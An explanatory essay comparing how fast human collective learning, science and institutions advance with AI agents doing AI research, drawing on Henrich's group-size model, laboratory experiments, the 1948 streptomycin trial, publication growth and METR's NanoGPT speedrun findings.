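# The speed of human cultural and institutional progress compared with AI-driven research

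## What is being compared, and how speed is measured

Human knowledge grows mostly in groups. People try things, copy what works from one another and pass it on, so each generation starts with more than it could have worked out for itself. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out part of the research that improves AI, and some of their rounds of trial and error last minutes or hours, while a human research project may take months. Whether this speed lets AI systems overtake what humanity learns collectively depends on how much each round adds, how much of that lasts, and what "overtake" means.

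Collective learning is the growth of a group's shared knowledge as its members invent, copy, select and pass things on. In *Maps of Time*, the historian David Christian (2004) considers it the distinctive trait of humans, because language lets people pool information with great precision, and what one person adds can outlive that person. For example, a baker finds that dough left overnight makes a better loaf, a neighbour copies the method, and someone writes it down. A century later, people who have never heard of the baker still make bread that way.

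An institution is a set of rules and roles that outlasts the people in it. The weekly market where the baker sells the loaves is an institution, because its rules on weights, pitches and opening hours stay when stallholders retire and others take their places. Courts and scientific journals are institutions too. Customers at the market also help select which recipe spreads by coming back for the better loaf.

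A small-scale example of AI-driven research is a tool that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) published in March. It has an AI agent (a program that works through many steps towards a goal with little supervision) edit the code that trains a small language model, run the training for five minutes and check the result. The agent keeps the change if the model improved, discards it if not, and starts again. VentureBeat reports that the agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run.

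Inside AI companies, the work is larger and people do more of it. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

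The question goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Muehlhauser traces the argument to a paper Good wrote in 1959.

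### Four quantities and a rate

A research cycle is one pass of proposing an idea, testing it, judging the result and keeping what worked. Four quantities describe how fast these cycles build up knowledge, whether people or AI systems run them.

- Cycle time is the time from one improvement to the next that builds on it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics. It is not the length of a single experiment. Karpathy's agent trained for five minutes at a time, but if only one experiment in ten had produced an improvement, its cycle time would have been at least fifty minutes.
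- Gain per cycle is the proportion by which one cycle improves the stock of knowledge or capability.
- The number of parallel attempts is the number of people, teams or copies of an AI system working on the problem at once.
- Retention is the share of existing knowledge that survives a cycle. What does not survive is the loss, so a retention of 99% is a loss of 1%. A workshop that closes before its apprentices have learnt the trade is a case of loss. High retention is no guarantee of truth, since mistaken ideas can spread through collective learning as well, as OER Project's *Collective Learning*, a transcript for history teaching, points out.

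Three of the four fit into a simple formula. Suppose that a cycle of length $T$ adds a fraction $g$ to the stock, and that a fraction $\ell$ of the total then disappears. One cycle multiplies the stock by $(1+g)(1-\ell)$. A period $t$ contains $t/T$ cycles, so the stock grows exponentially, at a rate per unit of time of

$$r = \frac{\ln[(1+g)(1-\ell)]}{T}$$

and doubles every $\ln 2 / r$. Ord has the same relation in another form: the doubling time is the cycle time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor per cycle. For small percentages the rate is close to $(g-\ell)/T$. Halving the cycle time therefore does about as much good as doubling the net gain. If the loss is larger than the gain, the stock shrinks, and shorter cycles only make it shrink sooner.

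Parallel attempts have no separate term because they affect speed through the other terms. A hundred teams are more likely than one to find something good within the month, which raises the gain or shortens the cycle, though not a hundredfold. Economists call this shortfall the stepping-on-toes effect. It occurs because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and spend time coordinating. AI agents can waste attempts in a similar way. Prime Intellect, an AI company, logged about 10,000 runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small model, and found that OpenAI's Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. The agents searched and combined known methods very well, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new results from humans to keep improving.

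The figures in the following table are invented. They describe no real society and no real AI system.

| Cycle time | Gain per cycle | Loss per cycle | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 1% | about 18 years |
| One day | 0.01% | 0.005% | about 38 years |
| One day | 0.05% | 0.005% | about 4 years |

The daily process in the middle row runs 365 times as often as the yearly one but takes about twice as long to double its stock. To match the yearly process, it would need a gain of just under 0.016% a day. With no loss and the same gain of 0.01%, its doubling time would fall to 19 years, still slightly longer than that of the yearly process. In the bottom row, the daily gain is five times larger, and the daily process doubles its stock much sooner than the yearly one. Cycle frequency alone is therefore not enough to distinguish these cases.

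The formula also treats the gain and the loss as constant. In real research they seldom are, because easy discoveries run out and better tools sometimes make the next discovery easier. The formula is best used to measure speed over a given period, and is a poor basis for a forecast over decades.

### A case with real numbers

Few human efforts are documented well enough to use in the formula. One exception is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight graphics processors. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the contest's history in April. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, each with a new version of the code, and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. They set a record about every nine days, with an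 average gain of between 4% and 5%, and speed doubled roughly every four and a half months.

This is very fast compared with most human learning, but much of the progress came from ideas developed outside the contest. On METR's classification, ideas that contributors took directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7 in the total, ideas they adapted for a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6. One record gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library. The nine-day cycle relied on years of work by other researchers, and the same caution applies to any fast AI loop that starts from published human work.

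The record is less complete in other respects. It contains only successes, so nobody can count the failed attempts. Retention looks close to complete because the code carries every earlier improvement forward. But the compiled program had been silently ignoring one setting, and people missed the fault for months until an AI research agent called Station found it.

In July METR (2026) used the same contest to compare people with AI agents. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a 1% improvement took around 16 hours of human labour, or about $2,400, but it calls this figure highly uncertain. METR then ran six costly agent runs starting from a record set in March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished on re-testing because they came from random variation between runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains,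 although METR thought that only about 70% of the best models' contributions were fit to merge into the shared code. The budget at which human labour became more cost-effective than the agent ranged from nothing to about $3,000, depending on the model. Agents of this kind do well early and then level off, so their gain per cycle in the first hours is a poor predictor of their later gains.

The speedrun also has the advantage of a natural unit, minutes of training time, which most knowledge lacks. There is no agreed unit for medicine, law or intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the growth. Ord gives the example of chess programs. On the Elo scale, the usual rating system, they have improved roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A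 claim that AI capability grows by some percentage per cycle therefore needs a stated scale.

### What "outpace" can mean

In the most direct sense, AI-driven research "outpaces" human collective learning if it adds a larger percentage to its stock each year than human learning adds to its own. The formula above covers only this meaning. The closest evidence so far comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share,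 so outsiders cannot check it. The estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to measure, and it compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with the rate at which humanity learns.

"Outpace" can also mean that AI systems build up a larger total stock of knowledge and abilities than people have. A stock can grow faster than another and still remain smaller for a long time. In the invented figures used earlier, the AI stock doubles about every 4 years and the human stock about every 18. If the AI stock starts at a thousandth of the human one, it needs about 55 years to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base their forecast on both growth and total. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people, and they expect overall research effort to surge only once the AI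 total begins to rival the human one. That forecast is about research effort, and how much knowledge the effort would produce is a separate question.

The human and AI stocks of knowledge overlap in practice, because AI systems learn from human writing and people use what AI systems find. A fairer test of what AI adds may be whether it can rediscover a human finding it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from such a test at the research group Epoch AI. Recent models had to devise a training technique as good as one from a human-authored paper they did not know. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and a model might do better on another, but the result is evidence against treating fast research cycles as a sign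 that AI research already achieves what human research does.

Change can also outpace people by coming too fast for them to follow. Speed in this sense is judged against how quickly people can understand and respond, more than against how much they know in total. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the underlying problem "asymmetric acceleration", because human thought and institutional timetables do not speed up as much as technology does. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead. Its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the final trial results came out. AISI similarly worries that faster AI development could outrun the work of measuring what new systems can do and testing safeguards for them.

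Institutions can fall behind AI even while AI systems know far less than humanity does. A rapid advance in one narrow skill, such as breaking into computer networks, would be enough if defenders needed months to repair the weaknesses. Institutions can also keep up when AI research grows very fast, for instance in a branch of pure mathematics where the results require no urgent decisions. If the pace of research at Anthropic doubled, whether a regulator with a 15-day notice period fell behind would depend on how many decisions the new pace forced on it and how long each one could wait.

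## How human groups accumulate knowledge

Collective learning starts with skills that people learn from one another. The Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) points out that techniques such as straightening gnarled wood are hard to work out, and that small errors make the arrow perform much worse. These arrows are a product of cumulative culture, the knowledge and practices that people build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone.

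### How a craft improves

A craft such as arrow-making changes because no two people practise it in quite the same way. Some makers experiment on purpose, while others forget a step, misjudge the wood or get lucky. Most of these changes make the arrow worse, but a few make it fly better.

Learners change a skill as they copy it. A beginner learning to make arrows can see the finished arrow and the maker's hands, but has to guess at the judgement behind each movement. Henrich therefore expects copies to be worse than the original on average, especially when the skill is complicated.

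These errors would pile up if people copied at random, but field studies and laboratory experiments show that people prefer to imitate those who are especially skilled, successful or respected. A lucky improvement then spreads, while most mistakes disappear because nobody copies the people who made them. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) compares ways of copying in simulations. Groups reached the most complex culture when learners picked the best version of each trait separately. They did less well when learners copied everything from the most successful person, including that person's bad habits, and worst when learners copied at random.

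People also make new inventions by combining existing ones. A bench vice combines a screw with a lever, and a wheelbarrow combines a lever with a wheel (Derex and Boyd, 2016, *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*). Variety is valuable because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of inventions. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190.

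Teaching reduces copying errors. An experienced maker can correct a learner's grip or point out a flaw in the wood that the learner would have missed. Laboratory work on knot-tying suggests that contact with an experienced partner helps people pass on the hardest knots, though some skills can improve over generations without teaching.

Someone who practises alone can experiment and keep what works, but soon stops improving. Henrich's explanation is that within a few generations a community adopts most of the improvements that ordinary experience suggests. The rest are counter-intuitive, and most people will never find them. If someone working alone finds one of these, it is lost when that person dies, but in a group others copy it and the next generation starts from the better version. Researchers call this the cultural ratchet, after the mechanism that turns only one way.

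A group can also know more than any of its members. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study of the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa, in which researchers recorded 32 medicinal plants in use but found nobody who knew all of them. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that innovation in general comes from social networks in this way, and that people give too much credit to a talented few.

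Shared technology may eventually level off. Each generation has to learn what its elders know before it can add anything, and the more there is to learn, the less time remains. The cultures in Mesoudi's simulations stopped growing more complex for this reason.

### Henrich's model of group size

Henrich turned part of this account into a mathematical model. In each generation, a group's $N$ learners all try to copy the person who was most skilled at a craft in the previous generation. Their resulting skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used for extreme values. Its peak lies $\alpha$ below the skill of the person they copy, so a typical learner falls short by $\alpha$. This shortfall is large for crafts that are hard to copy. The spread of the results depends on $\beta$, which is large for crafts that people interpret in very different ways.

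The average change in skill follows from two properties of the Gumbel distribution. Its mean lies $0.577\beta$ above its peak, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant named after Euler. The best of $N$ people lies, on average, $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)$ above the peak. By copying the best person rather than an average one, learners therefore start from a level $\beta \ln N$ higher. They then lose $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ on average because they copy imperfectly. The change in average skill per generation is the difference:

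$$\Delta \bar z = \beta \ln N - (\alpha - 0.577\beta) = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill holds steady when this is zero. Solving for $N$ gives the population of learners below which the craft declines:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, the threshold is about 616 learners. At that ratio, one learner has a chance of roughly 1 in 1,100 of surpassing the person they copy. With 616 learners, there is a 43% chance that at least one does, and the gains in the generations when this happens just make up for the losses in the others. If $\alpha$ is nine times $\beta$, the threshold rises to about 4,550. Each time the ratio rises by one, the number of learners needed is multiplied by about 2.7, so a craft that is only somewhat harder to copy may need a far larger group.

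The next table applies the equation to groups of different sizes.

| Learners | Change per generation, $\alpha/\beta = 7$ | Change per generation, $\alpha/\beta = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.21β | −2.21β |
| 1,000 | +0.48β | −1.52β |
| 5,000 | +2.09β | +0.09β |
| 50,000 | +4.40β | +2.40β |

A group that shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000 keeps improving at an easier craft, though more slowly, and begins to lose a harder one. Henrich used this result to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, while their stone tools got slightly better.

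$N$ counts the people who learn the craft and can learn it from one another. Henrich excludes children, older people and the sex that did not practise a given craft, and estimates that 4,000 Tasmanians included only about 800 such learners. Where neighbouring bands meet often, $N$ can be much larger than any one band.

In the terms used earlier for research cycles, a generation is the cycle time, copying error reduces retention, and $N$ is the number of parallel attempts. Extra attempts bring diminishing returns because the gain is logarithmic, so multiplying the number of learners by ten always adds $2.3\beta$ per generation. Perfect copying would prevent improvement as well as loss, since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would both be zero. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* finds the same tension in real societies, where faithful copying, variety and close contact can each help or harm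 innovation.

The thresholds of 616 and 4,550 are illustrations, because Henrich did not measure $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for any real craft. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would. Other researchers could still test the broader prediction that larger groups of learners have more elaborate technology.

### Tool kits and laboratory groups

Islands are good places to test how population size affects technology because the sea limits contact, which makes it clearer who could learn from whom. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfish gear of ten island groups at around the time Europeans first arrived. They counted the tools and scored each by its number of working parts. As the columnist Matt Ridley explains, a stick for prying clams off the reef scored one, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored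 16. Island groups with larger populations, up to 275,000 in Hawaii, had more varied and complex tools.

Kline and Boyd compared only ten cases, and Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, disputes that the Oceanian data support Henrich's model. However, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which covers 40 small farming and herding groups, supports Kline and Boyd's result. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts, so most of the variation must have other causes. The effect did not depend on how often food ran short.

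These comparisons also don't establish the direction of causation. Better tools feed more people, so good technology may produce large populations as well as result from them, a problem Henrich acknowledges. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the group size.

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a demonstration of how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew their own over 15 rounds (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*). Between rounds they could see the others' scores and study how one other player had worked. Larger groups developed more effective designs, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded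 that larger groups had done worse, so the experiment is weak support for either conclusion.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2014) varied the number of people each learner could watch. In one experiment, learners used unfamiliar software to reproduce an image, and their results became examples for the next generation, for ten generations. Performance improved across generations only when learners could study five predecessors rather than one. In a second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie difficult knots. The skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one person to copy. The journalist Ed Yong (2013) presented this work and Derex's as evidence that larger, more sociable groups are better at maintaining complex traditions. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, by Kempe and Mesoudi, also reports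 a benefit of group size, among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite in an experiment with paper planes. Flight distances improved over the generations when each participant had one earlier plane-maker to learn from, but not when there were two or four. The larger groups had produced better planes to copy, but an exploratory analysis suggested that people shown several planes could not remember enough to copy the best one well. Even with a single example, participants improved only about as much as people who practised alone.

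Henrich's model leaves out this difficulty because everyone in it recognises the most skilled person and can study them without spending time or effort. Together, the experiments suggest that more examples help when learners can tell which one is best and have time to learn from it.

### Why full connection can slow a group down

How much people can learn from each other depends only partly on group size. Derex and Boyd kept the size fixed and varied who could see whose work. They divided 144 students into 24 groups of six and asked each student to develop a remedy for a virtual virus over 72 trials. A remedy combined three ingredients, and the six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations. Two of these combinations each unlocked a new ingredient and opened a separate path, A or B, along which better ingredients unlocked still better ones. After the third step on either path, students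 could progress only by combining the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

In half of the groups, all six members saw one another's results after every trial. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials each student saw only their partner's results. After that, students took turns visiting another pair for three trials at a time.

None of the 12 fully connected groups reached the third step on both paths. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups (58.3%) did, and all seven went on to combine the two. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, because a good discovery reached everyone at once. In almost 70% of cases, students adopted a new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. But as a result, the whole group soon followed a single path, and going back to the other would have meant lower scores for a while. Fully connected groups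 found their best remedy after only 35 trials on average, about halfway through the game.

Separation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, pairs that had started on different paths switched to the same one after they learned through visits of a higher score elsewhere.

By design, progress in the game required combining two lines of work, which favoured partly connected groups. In an earlier experiment, Mason and Watts found that well-connected groups did better at searching a map for its most rewarding spot. Players could jump to any point at any time, so a group that had settled on a poor spot could still leave it. Derex and Boyd think technology is usually more like their own game, since most inventions depend on earlier ones. The same trade-off could arise among AI agents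 that all copy the best result so far.

The game also made copying easy, so a pair of students was unlikely to forget what they knew. In real life, a small isolated group loses skills more easily. Derex and Boyd therefore expect a middle level of contact to work best outside the laboratory, with enough isolation to preserve different approaches and enough exchange to combine them and replace what someone forgets. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) also concluded in *Divide and conquer* that intermediate levels of fragmentation produce the most accumulation.

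### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) make the broadest criticism of Henrich's model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object first to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and later from a mixture of relatives, neighbours and their own practice. In simulations, group size has no effect on skill when learners copy only a parent or whatever most people do. When they copy at random, it matters only within a certain range.

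Henrich had considered learning from parents in his original paper. If learners copy the most skilled person a share $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the change per generation becomes

$$\Delta \bar z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

Progress slows, but the threshold stays the same. At $p = 0$, the equation gives no change at all, so it assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they did lose some, the group would need more learners to maintain its skill level. Henrich's result therefore still holds with a moderate amount of learning from parents, but it depends on at least some people seeking out the most skilled.

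The definition of complexity is another weak point. Henrich calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. Others define complexity by the number of parts in a tool or, like the economist Herbert Simon, by how much the parts depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population plays a much smaller role in the models under Simon's definition. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group that loses its best craftspeople need not give up the craft. Its members can practise longer, trade for what they need or accept a smaller catch.

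Their case also rests on evidence from real societies. They looked for studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause, such as how often people moved or the risk of food running out, and found eight. Only two supported an effect of population size. One was Kline and Boyd's, and the other compared farming and herding groups from several continents. In four of the remaining six, environmental risk was the only factor that correlated with complex tools. *Tool use as adaptation* describes one such result, from North American hunter-gatherers of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, and suggests that specialised tools are worth the trouble of making where a failed hunt can mean hunger.

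Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied with a letter, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, in the same journal. Kline and Boyd had already made an argument that answers the negative studies. They argued that tests on continental peoples need to measure contact, because a band of a few hundred may share ideas with thousands of neighbours. That is a fair reading of Henrich's $N$, and it could explain why the effect appears among islanders but not among mainland hunter-gatherers. It also means that a mismatch between census figures and tools can neither confirm nor refute the model without data on who learnt from whom.

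Group size could matter even if Henrich is wrong about the mechanism. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* gives simpler reasons: a large group contains more people who might invent something, and it is less likely to lose a tool through the deaths of the few people who can make it. Neither reason requires learners to find and copy the most skilled person.

Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the division of labour may also matter. Larger societies tend to have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can practise far longer than a farmer who forges the occasional tool, and so can master a harder craft. Yet an apprentice smith has only a few smiths to learn from, which in Henrich's model should make the craft harder to sustain. Neither of the two supportive studies controlled for specialisation, so large populations may have had better tools partly because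 they had more specialists.

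## What the scientific method and markets added

An apprentice smith can learn only from smiths nearby. From the fifteenth century onwards, people in Europe and later elsewhere built institutions that eased this limit. Printing and journals let people learn from strangers, controlled experiments helped them judge ideas by their results, and markets rewarded those who found cheaper ways to make things. People still invented and copied as before, but each institution changed a particular step, and some steps sped up far more than others.

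### Learning from strangers

Printing reduces the copying shortfall in Henrich's model for anything people can put on paper, and it lets far more learners study the best example. Scribes who copy a book by hand repeat earlier mistakes and add their own, while a printer sets the type once, runs off hundreds of identical copies and can correct errors in the next edition. Printing also improves retention, because a fire that destroys one library leaves the copies in other towns.

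Europeans had printed books for about three centuries before the Industrial Revolution. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) concludes that printing alone was not decisive. He puts more weight on "access costs", meaning the money, time and effort a person needs to acquire knowledge that someone else already has. For example, a mine owner around 1700 who wanted to drain a flooded shaft had to find out that a suitable pump existed, locate someone who understood it, pay for the knowledge or travel to get it, and decide whether to believe what he heard.

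Knowledge became easier to share during the eighteenth century. The coach from London to Edinburgh took 10 to 12 days in the mid-1750s and 45.5 hours in 1836, so people and books travelled five or six times as fast. Authors gave up Latin, lending libraries opened, and engineers began to print their results as tables. In 1718 Henry Beighton published a table for Thomas Newcomen's steam engine that listed the cylinder size needed to pump between 48 and 440 hogsheads (large barrels) of water an hour. A mine owner could look up the right size without paying for a trial engine.

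Many skills were never written down. Travelling craftsmen taught them in person, and industrial spies stole them. The historian John R. Harris, whose work Mokyr discusses, doubts that books did much for mining and metalworking in the early stages of industrialisation. Mokyr replies that a book could be useful even if it did not teach the craft, because an explanation of why a technique works helps people adapt it.

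### Testing, credit and trust

A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps everything else as similar as possible. This improves on the usual habit of copying successful people. A farmer's excellent harvests may come from the soil, the seed or luck. Neighbours who sow two kinds of seed in the same field can tell which is better and adopt it without copying everything else the farmer does, like the learners who did best in Mesoudi's simulations.

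Journals let scientists report results faster than books did. *Philosophical Transactions*, which began in London in 1665, printed short, dated reports, so readers could see who had found something first. Mokyr thinks Newcomen must have seen the sketches of early engines and pumps that Denis Papin published there between 1685 and 1700.

The dates mattered because scientists had begun to credit a discovery to whoever announced it first. Under this priority rule, a scientist who keeps a result secret risks losing the credit. Medieval scholars and craftsmen often had good reason to keep their knowledge secret. By the late seventeenth century, natural philosophers were expected to disclose both their findings and their methods, and any competent person willing to learn the language of the field could join in. Open publication can reduce the stepping-on-toes effect, since people can see what others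 have already done and avoid duplicating it. But the priority rule can also increase the effect by encouraging several teams to race for the same result, and the losers' work may add little.

Full disclosure also lets other people replicate the work to see whether they get the same result. The Royal Society, the London academy whose secretary founded *Philosophical Transactions*, took the motto *nullius in verba*, "on no one's word". Nobody can check everything, but Mokyr argues that scepticism among specialists made it easier for outsiders to trust them, because a manufacturer could assume that rival specialists had already tried to refute a published claim. How far that trust is justified depends on how well specialists check each other's work, and many published findings have failed when other researchers repeated the work.

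In the nineteenth century, research became a career. German universities combined teaching with original research, so students also learnt how to make discoveries. Chemical companies then hired these graduates for their own laboratories, and Thomas Edison opened a laboratory for invention at Menlo Park in New Jersey in 1876. Universities pass on research skills that are hard to write down, so fewer of those skills are lost. An industrial laboratory can put dozens of people to work on one problem and keep the project going when somebody leaves.

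### One cycle from start to finish

The development of streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work well against tuberculosis, included every step of a research cycle. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* credits Albert Schatz, who worked in Selman Waksman's laboratory, with discovering the drug in 1944. Streptomycin was 50 times as effective as an earlier candidate at killing the tuberculosis bacterium in the test tube, and less toxic to animals. Two researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota found that it protected infected guinea pigs, and small trials in patients followed immediately.

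Judging whether streptomycin worked was harder than proposing or testing it. Tuberculosis of the brain's lining killed nearly everyone who had it, so doctors could credit streptomycin when a patient survived. Tuberculosis of the lungs, which was much more common, has many stages, and some patients improved without the drug. To find out whether streptomycin helped patients with the lung disease, doctors needed to know how they would have done without it.

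Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician, had argued for at least a decade that trials should assign patients to treatments at random. Many doctors rejected the idea. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* explains that money was so short after the Second World War that the British government could buy enough streptomycin for only 55 patients. Since most patients would have to go without the drug anyway, the Medical Research Council could defend random assignment as a fair way to allocate it.

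The Council enrolled 107 patients with severe tuberculosis in both lungs. It used sealed envelopes, prepared from a table of random numbers, to assign 55 to streptomycin with bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone, then the usual treatment. Random assignment stopped doctors from giving the drug to the patients they thought most likely to recover. The specialists who assessed the chest X-rays did not know which treatment each patient had received, so their hopes for the drug could not influence their judgments. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. X-rays showed considerable improvement in 28 patients on the drug and 4 of the others.

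The Council published these results in 1948. Doctors kept the drug but soon had to change how they used it, because the bacterium became resistant during treatment. Two Bristol doctors, Corner and Mason (1951), warned in *Streptomycin* that this happened "with great rapidity". The Council was already running its next trial, which compared streptomycin, a second drug called PAS, and the two together. The results came out in 1950, and *Brain Tuberculosis* reports that the combination was the most effective. Further trials of newer drugs in the 1970s and 1980s led to a six-month course of treatment, according to *Mind the gap*, a history of how doctors manage the disease.

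The first improvement that built on the 1948 randomised result came about two years after it. This was quick, considering that the 1948 result alone required six months of waiting to see which patients lived. The Veterans Administration started an American trial of streptomycin soon after the drug's discovery, which ran for more than eight years and enrolled over 7,000 people with 22 classes of the disease.

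The 1948 trial also gave medical researchers a method they could copy. In 1957 the Medical Research Council set up working parties to plan trials for several kinds of cancer, each with a statistician among its members. *As Depressing As It Was Predictable?*, a history of lung cancer trials in Britain, suggests that this programme was at least as much about developing the method as about finding treatments. A better way of testing can make every later round of research more productive, including in fields its inventors never had in mind.

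### How fast science has grown

Most attempts to measure the growth of science count publications, because the records go back centuries. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four large databases and estimated that the total number of publications grew by 4.10% a year on average and doubled every 17.3 years. A model that allowed the rate to change over time fitted the data much better:

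| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

At the latest rate, the literature grows about sevenfold during a 40-year career. Growth was slower in the preceding period, which included two world wars and two depressions. Some wartime research continued in secret, so publications fell more than research did.

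Estimates of how fast science grows depend on the data and the period. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014) used different data and found three phases, with the growth rate about tripling from each phase to the next. It estimated growth of 2.96% a year in recent decades, compared with 5.08% in the later study.

A count of papers is also a poor measure of knowledge. Researchers can split one result into several papers, and a paper that turns out to be wrong counts as much as one that transforms a field. Bornmann and colleagues used cumulative totals, which in effect assume 100% retention, even for papers that nobody has read for a century.

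The growth seems to have come mainly from more researchers rather than faster ones. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that papers per scientist, adjusted for co-authorship, have not risen over the past century. Science has gained parallel attempts, but there is little sign here that the average scientist completes research cycles more quickly.

Several steps in a scientific project remain slow. A doctorate commonly takes four to six years, and peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper before a journal accepts it, often takes several months. A new medicine typically takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval. The scientific literature can still grow steadily, because thousands of students train while other people's papers are under review, but the delays add up for any single idea that needs a trained specialist,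 a published result and then a clinical trial.

The people who lead a field can also slow selection. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened when leading life scientists died early. An early death is unlikely to result from the state of the field, so any change afterwards probably has something to do with the scientist's absence. In the working-paper version, which covers 452 such deaths, they found that the scientists' collaborators published far fewer articles in the affected fields, while people who had never worked with the deceased scientists published 8.6% more on average. These additional articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the field.

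The likely explanation is that newcomers had held back while the leading scientist was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and financial barriers all kept outsiders away, and concluded that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long". But an increase of 8.6% is modest. Most outside work in these fields went on while the star was alive, and the study covers only the life sciences.

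### Why useful knowledge began to grow steadily

People made important inventions long before modern science, but these didn't start sustained growth. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper on that year's economics prize, shows that income per person in England and Sweden barely rose overall between 1300 and 1700, despite better ploughs, windmills and the printing press. Since the early nineteenth century, it has grown by about 1.5% a year in both countries, which doubles income in about 47 years. At 0.2% a year, the rate Mokyr uses as a contrast, doubling would take almost 350 years.

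Joel Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his explanation of the change. He distinguishes two kinds of useful knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge consists of recipes for making something work. Propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature, and at its best explains why a recipe works. Someone with only the recipe can improve it by varying the steps, but has no guide to which variations are worth trying. For example, some inventors wasted years on perpetual motion machines, which anyone with a good grasp of physics would have known were impossible.

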